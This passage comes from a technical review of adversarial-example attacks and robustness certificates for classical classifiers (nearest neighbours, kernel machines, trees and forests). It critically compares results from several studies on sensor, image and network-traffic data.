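Overlap is probably not the whole explanation, because the budget was also small compared with typical distances between windows. With one neighbour, a shift of 0.05 in all twelve features cannot change a decision if the nearest window of another class is at least 0.35 further away than the nearest window of the same class. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, two random windows are typically about 4.9 apart, so many decisions could have that margin even without near-copies.

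The perturbations may also be impossible to produce with a real vibration. The study changes the twelve features directly, but the features are related by their usual definitions. For example, the impulse factor equals the crest factor times the shape factor. Moving every feature by exactly 0.03 will generally break such relations. The study's attacker can insert altered features just before the classifier, while someone who could only shake the machine would have fewer options.

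### Photographs reduced to edge directions

The order looks quite different in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, January 2026), which used CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels. The classifiers received a histogram of oriented gradients for each image instead of its pixels. This method divides an image into small square cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of several directions. (These gradients are changes in brightness across the image, not gradients of a loss.) The researchers wanted to know whether such a coarse summary would filter out perturbations computed on a neural network.

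The experiments used gradient-sign perturbations computed on VGG16, a large image network, with a budget of 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel. Edge features were then extracted from the altered images. The budget limits the change to each pixel but not to each feature. In a smooth patch of sky, where real edges are faint, a small pixel pattern could change the recorded edge directions considerably.

The table shows what fraction of its accuracy on unperturbed images each classifier lost. The baseline uses six edge directions and cells of 8 × 8 pixels, with ε = 4/255.

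| Setting | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Kernel machine | Linear machine | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 44% | 41% | 58% | 35% | 42% |
| Three edge directions | 56% | 40% | 53% | 25% | 32% |
| Contrast evened out over 3 × 3 cells | 17% | 51% | 31% | 27% | 30% |
| Baseline, ε = 8/255 | 74% | 58% | 82% | 57% | 58% |

In the baseline setting, the Gaussian-kernel machine had the largest relative loss, although it was almost unaffected on the bearings. Nearest neighbours lost the most with three edge directions and the least when contrast was evened out over larger blocks. These two cases differed only in how the image was described.

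The ranking also depends on whether robustness is measured by the share of accuracy lost or by the accuracy that remains. The kernel machine started with much higher accuracy than the others, so it could lose the largest share and still be the most accurate. In six of the seven settings that Hsain and colleagues tested at ε = 4/255, it had the highest accuracy under the gradient-sign attack, but at ε = 8/255 it had the lowest.

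A more serious problem is that the researchers tested the classifiers on perturbed copies of the training images. They also report cross-validated accuracy for the baseline features, which measures performance on unperturbed images that a classifier has not seen. The next table compares the figures.

| Classifier | Unseen images, unperturbed | Training images, unperturbed | Training images, perturbed |
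| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

Perturbing the training images lowered the kernel machine's accuracy on them by 43 percentage points. Its accuracy on new, unaltered photographs was 41 points lower than on the unaltered training images. Most of its apparent fragility could therefore come from losing the advantage of having memorised the training set. Nearest neighbours had a similar advantage. With k = 3, an unaltered training image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, which guarantees one correct vote out of three. Even after perturbation, nearest neighbours classified training images correctly more often than new ones.

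The linear support vector machine was about equally accurate on training and unseen images, so its loss of 35% is the least affected by memorisation. For the other classifiers, neither column of unperturbed accuracy is a proper baseline, because the perturbed images are altered copies of their training images. The classifiers might rank differently if unseen photographs were perturbed instead.

Differences of a few percentage points mean little here. The neural network scored 48.5% on unperturbed images in the baseline setting and 42.0% in the ε = 8/255 setting, although the features were the same, and Hsain and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds. They conclude that vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems. Their data show that reducing an image to edge directions does not remove the effect of the perturbation, most clearly for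 the linear support vector machine, but are weak evidence about which classifier is the most robust.

### Network traffic

Raj and colleagues reported the largest loss for a forest in an intrusion-detection study published in June 2026. They trained a random forest and two neural networks to sort network connection records, called flows, into benign traffic and eleven kinds of attack. The data set has 1.23 million flows, and they scaled each of its 30 features to a standard deviation of 1. They attacked each neural network using its own gradient, and the forest using perturbations computed on one of the neural networks. They call that network convolutional, although it consists of six fully connected layers.

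| Accuracy | Fully connected network | Recurrent network | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unperturbed | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Gradient-sign, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| Gradient-sign, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| Iterative attack, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| Iterative attack, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest's score collapsed at the smallest budget, a hundredth of a standard deviation per feature, even though the forest faced the less demanding type of test. A better-aimed attack could only lower that score further. By ε = 0.1, however, the iterative attack had brought all three models within two percentage points of each other, so the networks' advantage holds only for small budgets.

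The forest's accuracy stayed close to 26.9%, the share of benign flows in the test set, as the budget grew tenfold. A model that labelled every flow benign would have that accuracy and an average F1 score, weighted by class size, of 0.114. The forest's weighted F1 under the gradient-sign attack was between 0.112 and 0.116, so it probably labelled nearly every flow benign and missed nearly every network attack.

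Raj and colleagues blame the sharp thresholds of trees in general, but the choice of features offers a more specific explanation. Five of the 30 features are the flow's identifier, source port, destination port, protocol and timestamp. If the creators of the data set launched each attack in its own session, a tree could separate many attacks from benign traffic with a few cuts on the timestamp, without any information about what the traffic did. The flow identifier is a worse feature, because the researchers replaced each distinct identifier with an integer code. With a million evenly spread codes, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations changes a flow's code by about 2,900, which makes it the code of a different connection.

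As in the example with three groups of machines, standard training does not penalize a model for relying on such features. A forest trained on these data may well reach its 99.98% accuracy by using identifiers and times, and lose that accuracy once their values change slightly. The study does not report a test without those five features, which would show how much of the collapse in accuracy they caused. The networks used the same features and lost less accuracy at ε = 0.01, so thresholds may also have contributed.

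An attacker also could not make these changes at will. A flow's protocol is TCP, UDP or ICMP, with no values in between, and a port number must be a whole number. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations need not correspond to valid traffic. The result describes how the forest responds to changes in its numerical inputs and does not measure how often a real intruder would get through. It may also be specific to this data set, since a traffic study from November 2026, grouped with the evidence from exact search, found forests robust.

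### How hard a borrowed perturbation tests each classifier

How much a transferred gradient-sign perturbation hurts a model depends on how often the direction chosen for the surrogate is also harmful there. Suppose the tested model's score is roughly a weighted sum of the features near the input, with weights w₁, …, w_d. A direct attack with budget ε can move the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

If the surrogate has the right sign on features that carry a share p of that total, the transferred attack moves the score only 2p − 1 times as much as a direct attack, because the features with the wrong sign cancel some of the effect. With p = 0.6, the score moves a fifth as much, so a model that a direct attack could defeat at ε = 0.05 would appear safe up to ε = 0.25.

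The same calculation applies to one nearest neighbour, with the differences between the two competing stored points in place of the weights. If a tree's decision depends on a single nearby threshold, however, it matters only whether the surrogate moves that feature in the right direction, and errors on other features have no effect. When the surrogate has the right sign 60% of the time, 60% of such decisions change at the full budget. An equally imperfect surrogate is therefore a much harder test for the tree than for a method that adds up many features. This bias favours nearest neighbours and kernel machines over trees, which is also how they ranked on the motor bearings. A neural network also adds up features, but a neural surrogate is likely to have the right sign for it more often, which may be why it ranked between the two groups.

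The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient and on the variance of the surrogate's loss. The dependence on gradient size matches the formula, in which larger weights mean a larger effect, but it does not help explain transfer to trees or nearest neighbours, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

A transferred gradient-sign test also covers very few of the possible directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that a model's adversarial examples span a connected region of about 25 dimensions. The regions of two models are more likely to intersect when they have more dimensions. A single gradient-sign step on the surrogate produces only one point in the surrogate's region, and that point may lie outside the other model's region even if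 the two regions overlap.

Making the attack stronger on the surrogate does not necessarily make it transfer better. In the photograph study, the single-step gradient-sign attack reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 98% to about 18%, and a ten-step iterative attack reduced it to about 1%. But the single-step attack did more damage in all 40 combinations of classifier and setting. It also reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, another image network, from 90% to 77%, while the iterative attack reduced it only to 83%. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the extra steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other models do not share.

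*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) tested attacks on classifiers that recognise a person's activity from body-worn sensors. Attacks meant to cause any error usually transferred well, while those aimed at a particular wrong answer succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time. Transfer fell sharply as the training data of the surrogate and the target became less alike. In the bearing study, both models' training data came from the same recordings, so a mismatch in the data is unlikely to explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier withstood the transferred perturbations.

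The evidence that forests are vulnerable is therefore stronger than the evidence that nearest neighbours are robust. The forest's worst-case accuracy on the traffic data at ε = 0.01 is at most 26.8%, but the F1 score of 0.99 for nearest neighbours on the bearings shows only that they resist one perturbation direction per window, chosen to harm another model. The nearest-neighbour certificate covers every direction, and computing it would require only the distances from each test window to the stored ones.

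## Gradient and query attacks on the models themselves

A direct attack is a harder test for a model than a perturbation transferred from another model. Its effectiveness depends on what information the attacker can get from the model. A kernel support vector machine has a smooth score, so an attacker can follow its gradient. A nearest-neighbour vote has no gradient, but an attacker can build a smooth approximation of the vote and use the gradient of that. Attacks on trees usually query the model repeatedly and keep the changes that help the attack.

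### Following the slope of a kernel machine's score

For a Gaussian kernel, differentiating the score gives

∇f(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

Following this slope downhill moves an input away from nearby training points with positive labels and towards those with negative ones. For the seventh machine in the sensor example, with γ = 10, all weights equal to 1 and b = 0, the gradient is about (−7.6, −2.5). Raising either reading lowers the score, so the gradient-sign perturbation at ε = 0.05 is again a rise of 0.05 in both readings. Based on the gradient, the score should fall by 0.51, but it falls by 0.57 because the slope steepens along the way. For the same reason, a rise of about 0.12 in both readings is enough to change the decision, less than the 0.14 estimated from the gradient at the starting point.

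Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore recomputes the gradient many times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
2. Move every feature a small step in its harmful direction.
3. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to that limit.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

A common variant, AutoPGD, adjusts the step size as it goes.

Gradient search against kernel machines predates most work on adversarial examples. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013) used it on detectors of malicious PDF files, including support vector machines, and found them easy to evade.

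### Kernel machines against neural networks

In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues published a much broader comparison. They trained three kinds of kernel machine: support vector machines (hinge loss), kernel ridge regression (squared loss) and kernel logistic regression (logistic loss). All three compute a score as a weighted sum of kernel values, but training with different losses gives different weights. The comparison also included fully connected neural networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image.

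The main tests used Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits), which are all sets of small greyscale images. The researchers picked each model's settings for accuracy on unperturbed images, attacked it with both 100-step PGD and AutoPGD, and kept the lower of the two accuracies.

Their γ is the power to which the kernel raises the distance, not the width parameter used here. It is 1 for the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), and 2 for the Gaussian. The length scale σ sets the width, and for their Gaussian kernel the width parameter is 1/(2σ²).

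The next table shows accuracy for four models with ordinary training.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 8/255 | KMNIST, ε = 0 | KMNIST, ε = 8/255 | KMNIST, ε = 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.02% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| Kernel ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
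| Kernel logistic regression, Laplacian | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines have a clear advantage at 8/255, a change of about 3% of the pixel range. On KMNIST at the same budget, both convolutional networks are still ahead, and WideResNet has lost fewer percentage points than either kernel machine. The order reverses by 20/255, so the kernel machines are more robust on KMNIST only at the larger budgets.

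At 40/255 on KMNIST, one model stands far apart from the rest.

| Model | Accuracy on KMNIST at ε = 40/255 |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel logistic regression, Gaussian | 73.4% |
| LeNet, robust training | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, robust training | 20.1% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 16.2% |
| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian | 12.5% |
| Kernel logistic regression, Laplacian | 12.5% |
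| LeNet, ordinary training | 4.1% |

The support vector machine has the same kernel as the leading model but scores 57 points less. The Laplacian version of logistic regression has the same loss but scores 61 points less. So neither the Gaussian kernel nor the logistic loss alone explains the 73.4%. The search ranges for the length scale also differed between losses, and part of the gap may come from the length scales selected. The robustly trained networks were trained against a budget of 16/255 but tested against one two and a half times as large.

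The 73.4% is therefore weak evidence about support vector machines, whose own results are good but less dramatic. With either kernel, they withstood the attacks better overall than the ordinary fully connected network and LeNet on the three greyscale sets. The Laplacian support vector machine was also 0.6 points more accurate than the fully connected network on unperturbed Fashion-MNIST images.

Kernel logistic regression trades some accuracy on unperturbed images for robustness. The Gaussian version scored 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with LeNet's 90.5%, and 97.5% on QMNIST, compared with LeNet's 98.9%. In applications where attacks are rare, the lower accuracy may matter more than the robustness.

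The researchers also estimated the smallest harmful perturbation for several hundred images by repeating the attack at larger and smaller budgets. On KMNIST, the change needed to fool kernel logistic regression on a typical image was nearly twice as large as for either robustly trained network. Because these estimates come from an attack, they are upper limits on the true minimum for every model.

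The kernel machines' advantage is weaker on harder images. In five two-class problems from the CIFAR-10 photographs, they beat the fully connected network in four, by up to 4 points. But LeNet roughly matched them under L2 attacks and did better under L∞ attacks. The study also tested three tabular datasets with CaFA, an attack that produces only valid records. The kernel machines had the advantage on all but the Adult census data.

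### What the width and smoothness of the kernel change

Shorter length scales (larger γ in this report's notation) made the kernel machines harder to attack. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a narrow kernel approaches a nearest-neighbour classifier, though attacks may also work less well on narrow kernels. Regularisation made little difference until it was strong enough to reduce ordinary accuracy.

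Yadav and colleagues tested how a kernel's smoothness affects robustness using the Matérn family, which runs from the Laplacian, with a sharp peak at each training point, to the infinitely smooth Gaussian. They held the length scale and regularisation fixed, trained with the squared loss, and found that smoother kernels were less robust. With the logistic loss, however, the Gaussian was more robust than the Laplacian, so the effect of smoothness seems to depend on the rest of the model.

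Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about the robustness of Gaussian support vector machines. Han and Rubinstein (2017) found that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness made them much harder to evade by gradient descent. T. T. Wang's thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021) found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Yadav and colleagues reply that the Gaussian kernel is robust with proper tuning. If so, Gaussian support vector machines are too broad a category to rank, because their robustness depends on settings that many papers mention only in passing.

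### Gradient masking and how queries can reveal it

Gradient masking could inflate all these results. The gradient was zero in the earlier sensor example, but a large gradient can also mislead an attack.

Suppose a model's score falls by 5 for each unit increase in a feature x, with a tiny ripple of 0.001 × sin(20,000x) added. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.001, so it hardly affects the decision, but its slope swings between −20 and +20. The total slope therefore ranges from −25 to +15 and has the wrong sign at 42% of locations. An attacker who ignores the gradient and estimates the slope from the scores at x + 0.001 and x − 0.001 gets a value between −6 and −4, which has the right sign everywhere.

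SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, extends this comparison to many features. It draws a random sign for every feature, collects the signs in a vector Δ, and queries the loss on both sides of the input:

ĝ = [L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)] / (2α) · Δ.

The small number α sets the distance of the probes. The seventh machine's kernel score, whose true gradient is (−7.6, −2.5), illustrates why the formula works. With signs (+, +), the estimate is about (−10.2, −10.2). With signs (+, −), it is about (−5.1, +5.1). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is close to the true gradient.

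If such a query attack does more damage than an attack with full access to the gradient, the gradient must be a poor guide to the model's weaknesses. Yadav and colleagues found this in random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel with many random waves. For the Laplacian kernel, a few of those waves have extremely high frequencies, like the ripple above. The Laplacian classifiers looked very robust under PGD, but SPSA reduced their accuracy substantially.

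SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on the exact kernel machines. At 20/255 on KMNIST, Laplacian kernel ridge regression kept 83.4% accuracy under SPSA and 69.5% under PGD. The researchers conclude that these models do not mask their gradients.

I would put less weight on this test than they do.

A query attack that succeeds where PGD fails proves gradient masking, but a query attack can also fail because it is weak. The attack used here estimated each gradient from 16 pairs of queries, or 32 for logistic regression, on 784-pixel images. If every pixel matters equally, an estimate from 16 pairs has the right sign for only about 56% of the pixels. A step in that direction changes the score about a ninth as much as a step along the true gradient. Taking many steps makes up some of the difference, but an attack this noisy will detect only severe masking.

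The two attacks can also fail together. In the example of the six sensor machines, if the kernel is very narrow (γ = 10,000), the nearest healthy machine contributes only about 10⁻⁵⁹ to the seventh machine's score. Single-precision arithmetic, common on graphics processors, rounds that to zero. The gradient is then zero and every query returns the same loss, so neither attack moves the input, although in exact arithmetic a change of length 0.17 would still alter the decision. This cannot have happened in full to the models in the study, because a model whose scores all rounded to zero could not classify images accurately, but a milder version could have. The table of SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression covers Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where the model scored 73.4%. An attack that starts from an image of another class and needs only the predicted label would be a better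 check on that figure.

### Giving a neighbour vote a slope

A stored point has one vote if it is among the k nearest and none otherwise. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced this abrupt rule with a smooth one. In their attack, a stored point at distance d from the input has roughly

1 / (1 + exp(4(d − η)))

of a vote, where η stands for the distance to the k-th neighbour. If η is 6, a point at distance 5 has 98% of a vote, one at distance 6 has half, and one at distance 7 has 2%. The attack selects stored images from a nearby wrong class and follows the gradient that increases their share of the vote.

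They tried it on plain nearest neighbours, which compared the pixels of handwritten digits, along with two simpler attacks that need no gradient.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Average L2 length of successful changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.7% | – |
| Move towards the average image of another class | 5.9% | 8.6 |
| Move towards a few nearby images of another class | 78.3% | 8.6 |
| Smooth vote, limiting L2 length by a penalty | 9.9% | 6.6 |
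| Smooth vote, ε = 0.2 | 85.1% | 5.3 |

The 85.1% at a budget of a fifth of the pixel range is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and perhaps a loose one. The exact calculation by Wang, Liu and colleagues put the average smallest harmful change for a single nearest neighbour at 1.49 on handwritten digits. The changes of 5 to 9 found here are much larger, which suggests a poor search, though the number of neighbours may account for part of the difference.

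The smooth vote can leave the attack with little gradient to follow. With η = 6, a stored image at distance 8 contributes about 1/750 as much to the gradient as one at distance 6. To save time, Sitawarin and Wagner used the training-set average of η for every input, so for an unusual digit, all the useful stored images may be at distances where their contribution is negligible. They also made little effort to tune the attack.

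Their main target was a different classifier, deep k-nearest neighbours, which passes the image through a neural network and looks for neighbours among the network's internal features, layer by layer. The smooth-vote attack reduced its accuracy to 17.4% at ε = 0.2 and to 0% at ε = 0.3. An older attack had left it with 88.9% at ε = 0.2, so measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. The contrast with 85.1% for plain nearest neighbours makes sense, since a network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features. The distance guarantees for nearest neighbours still hold among the features, but they no longer bound how much the image must change to alter the prediction.

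In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) obtained a gradient differently, by training a small neural network to predict how the neighbours would vote and running standard attacks through it. By default, their nearest-neighbour classifier also worked on features from a network's last convolutional layer. On handwritten digits, a single gradient-sign step reduced accuracy to 44% when computed on the original network and to 15% when computed through the predicted vote. The predicted vote made little difference to an iterative attack, which left 2% accuracy without it and 1% with it. On Fashion-MNIST, it made the iterative attack slightly less effective. These figures concern a neural network with a neighbour vote at the end, so they are not evidence about nearest neighbours in general.

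### Querying trees and forests

An attacker who has a tree's structure can read its thresholds directly. Otherwise, the attacker has to find them by trial, and very small steps can fail to reveal them. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time by a tiny amount. In the sensor example, moving the first reading from 0.460 to 0.461 doesn't change the one-question tree's output, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero, which doesn't help the attacker locate the threshold at 0.5.

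A random search with large steps does much better. Suppose each query moves each reading up or down at random by the full budget of 0.05. Each query then has a 50% chance of raising the first reading to 0.51 and changing the decision, so the probability that at least one of five queries succeeds is 97%. Square Attack uses the same principle, proposing random changes within the budget and keeping those that raise the loss. HopSkipJump needs only predicted labels. It starts from an input that the model already assigns to another class, finds the boundary between that input and the original, and then moves along the boundary to get closer to the original.

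In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) ran 12 basic attacks against detectors of malicious network traffic. Some attacks could change every feature by up to 0.05. The others had a limit of 1 on the L1 length of the change, so they could change a single feature by up to twenty times as much. The table gives the highest success rate of any attack under each limit.

| Model | Each feature by at most 0.05 | L1 length at most 1 |
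| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 98.4% |
| Random forest | 37.7% | 97.9% |
| Boosted trees | 79.8% | 97.7% |
| Support vector machine | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Fully connected network | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Under the L1 limit, every model fails almost completely, so the results don't usefully rank them. Under the per-feature limit, the forest does far better than the support vector machine, the opposite of the motor-bearing result. That comparison is less reliable because the list of models doesn't specify the support vector machine's kernel, and because the forest faced only query attacks while the support vector machine also faced gradient attacks. The forest's true failure rate at 0.05 could therefore be well above 37.7%.

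In the *CARE* results, HopSkipJump succeeded against the forest 98% of the time and against the fully connected network 77% of the time. A gradient attack under the same L1 limit succeeded against that network 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that query attacks break tree models more easily than deep ones, but the network appeared more robust only because HopSkipJump was a weaker attack against it.

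*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026) shows that using the wrong query attack can be badly misleading. It reports tests on four security data sets, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Its robustness index is a model's average accuracy as ε rises from 0 to 0.3.

| Data set | Model | Unperturbed accuracy | Index, ZOO | Index, Square Attack | Index, HopSkipJump |
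| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing addresses | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing addresses | Boosted trees | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic | Boosted trees | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | Boosted trees | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
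| HIKARI-2021 traffic | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic | Boosted trees | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.949 for ZOO against the forest on UNSW-NB15.)

Square Attack reduced the boosted trees' index to less than half on all four data sets, although tests with ZOO alone would have made the trees look almost immune to attack on three of them. Giving ZOO more queries did not help, and on the phishing data the boosted trees' index stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200. ZOO did better against forests, probably because a forest averages many trees, so a small probe is more likely to cross a threshold in at least one.

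HopSkipJump was also unreliable. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index was 0.844 under HopSkipJump but 0.184 under Square Attack. Both attacks had small query budgets (150 queries for Square Attack), so even the lowest figures may be too high.

The same study also ran gradient attacks on a fully connected network, using two of the data sets. On phishing addresses, the network's index under a gradient-sign attack was 0.610, compared with 0.793 for the forest. On UNSW-NB15, the network scored 0.692 and the forest 0.184. Which model scored higher therefore depended on the data set, even though the researchers, scaling and budgets were the same. For UNSW-NB15, the researchers had replaced the names of protocols, services and connection states with integer codes, which may have made the forest fragile, as with the coded flow identifiers in the earlier traffic study.

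Gradient attacks also need carefully chosen settings. Rajhans and Khawarey at first found that PGD harmed the network less than a single gradient-sign step, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. They had used ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. In a separate test on UNSW-NB15, PGD with steps of 0.10 lowered the index to 0.674, compared with 0.713 for the single step.

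### One gene or many

Most of these attacks change many features slightly. Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in *adverSCarial*, also tried changing a single feature by any amount. They attacked five classifiers that identify cell types from the activity of thousands of genes. Each attack changed one gene's activity value across a whole group of cells and succeeded if the group's label changed. The changes included moderate shifts, switching the gene on or off, and values far outside anything in the data.

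On a standard set of blood cells, no single-gene change altered the forest's answer. Switching genes on or off produced six successful attacks on the support vector machine and none on the neural network. Extreme values produced 80 on the support vector machine and about 200,000 on the network. The network multiplies each input by a weight, so one enormous input can outweigh all the others. In a tree, increasing a value that has already passed a threshold has no further effect. Voting among the forest's 500 trees adds protection, because each split could choose from only 117 randomly drawn genes and most trees therefore probably ignored any given gene.

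Altering many genes could still change the forest's label. Fievet and colleagues altered genes one after another, querying the classifier to find which direction helped. Their probes were large enough to cross the forest's thresholds, so the method worked where ZOO's tiny probes might have failed. For one type of blood cell, changing the label took 9 altered genes for the support vector machine, 290 for the forest and 296 for the network. The support vector machine used a short list of the most informative genes, so the attacker had fewer to alter.

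The direction of a change mattered more than its size. In three of four trials on different tissues, raising every gene's value by half of its ranked range did not change the forest's label.

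## Exact search for the smallest perturbation, and certificates

When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack missed it. Exact search rules out the second possibility by finding the smallest harmful change, so its result is both the best possible attack and a certificate. It works well for single trees and for classifiers that use one nearest neighbour, but it can be very slow for large forests. For kernel machines, researchers have so far relied on certificates that can underestimate the size of the smallest harmful change.

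### Turning a tree into linear constraints

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems.

We can reuse the four-leaf tree from the theory of trees and the healthy input (0.46, 0.30) as an example. The tree first compares the first reading with 0.50. If the reading is above 0.50, the tree compares the second reading with 0.32; otherwise, it compares the second reading with 0.80. The leaves, in order, are healthy, faulty, healthy and faulty.

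1. **Threshold variables.** Let p₁ be 1 if the first reading is at most 0.50 and 0 otherwise. Define p₂ and p₃ in the same way for the second reading and the thresholds 0.80 and 0.32. A reading of at most 0.32 is also at most 0.80, so p₃ ≤ p₂.
2. **Leaf variables.** Let l₁, l₂, l₃ and l₄ be 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for the others, so l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1.
3. **Consistency.** The leaf must match the test results. The first test requires l₁ + l₂ = p₁. The other two require l₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄.
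4. **Changed decision.** If healthy leaves score +1 and faulty ones −1, the new score must not be positive: l₁ − l₂ + l₃ − l₄ ≤ 0.
5. **Distance.** For the L1 norm, minimise 0.04(1 − p₁) + 0.02(1 − p₃) + 0.48(1 − p₂). The first term is the rise that takes the first reading to 0.50. The second reading needs a rise of 0.02 to reach 0.32 and a further 0.48 to reach 0.80.

Only the last step depends on the norm. For L∞, the program minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

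| Norm | Smallest change | How it changes the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 1 feature | raise the second reading past 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.06 | raise both readings, past 0.50 and 0.32 |
| L2 | 0.045 | the same |
| L∞ | 0.04 | the same |

To solve the L1 version, the software first lets every variable take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. Half of the input can then go to leaf 1 and half to leaf 4, with a perturbation of 0.03. No real input can be split this way, but the result proves that the smallest real perturbation is at least 0.03. The software then tries p₁ = 1 and p₁ = 0 separately, which raises the lower limits to 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. Within the p₁ = 0 branch, p₃ = 0 gives a real solution with a perturbation of 0.06, and p₃ = 1 gives no solution. The software discards the p₁ = 1 branch because it cannot go below 0.25. If the search runs out of time, the lowest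 remaining limit is still a certified lower bound on the smallest perturbation.

In a forest, each tree has its own leaf variables, but all trees share the threshold variables. This sharing prevents the software from combining leaves whose boxes do not overlap. The changed-decision constraint sums the scores of all trees.

### Why large forests can be hard

The program's size grows only in proportion to the forest's, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a tree ensemble gives a positive score to any input at all, regardless of distance. No known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and one that did could be used to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check in polynomial time too.

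The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into trees. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it exceeds 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. With 13 clauses, a tree scores −13 if its clause is false and +1 otherwise. The total is 13 if every clause is true and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false, so it can be positive only if the logic problem has a solution.

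These trees have unequal scores, as boosted trees do, but the argument also works for a forest with equal votes. Each clause tree votes +1 or −1, and 12 extra trees always vote −1. The total is then +1 if all 13 clauses are true and at most −1 otherwise.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a forest trained on real data may be much easier. Yang and colleagues show that exact search takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. That doesn't help much with 100 trees of 32 leaves each, which have about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, although most are impossible.

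### Handwritten 2s and 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. They chose 100 test images that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each image that would make a model misclassify it, measured by L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distance.

| Model | Test error | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, 80 trees | 0.20% | exact |
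| Boosted trees, 1,000 trees | 0.25% | exact |
| Thirty linear classifiers per class | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression, two versions | 1.5% | exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | approximate |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | approximate |

The two tree ensembles were the least robust in all four norms, and perturbations with a tiny L1 or L2 norm were enough to change their predictions. The Gaussian-kernel support vector machine appeared to be the most robust. The neural network and the model built from sixty linear classifiers were about equally robust.

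The approximate searches used gradient descent for three of the norms and changed one pixel at a time for L0. They can miss the smallest change, so the neural network and the kernel machine may be less robust than they appear, and the kernel machine's first place is uncertain. But the results for the tree ensembles and the linear models are both exact, so the trees' low rank is not due to a weak attack on the linear models.

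Pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so a tree that separates blank pixels from faintly grey ones can have a threshold of 0.002. Such narrow gaps may explain part of the trees' fragility, but they can't explain the L0 result, because L0 does not measure the size of each change. For that norm, the trees' decisions must have depended on only a few pixels. The study did not include nearest neighbours.

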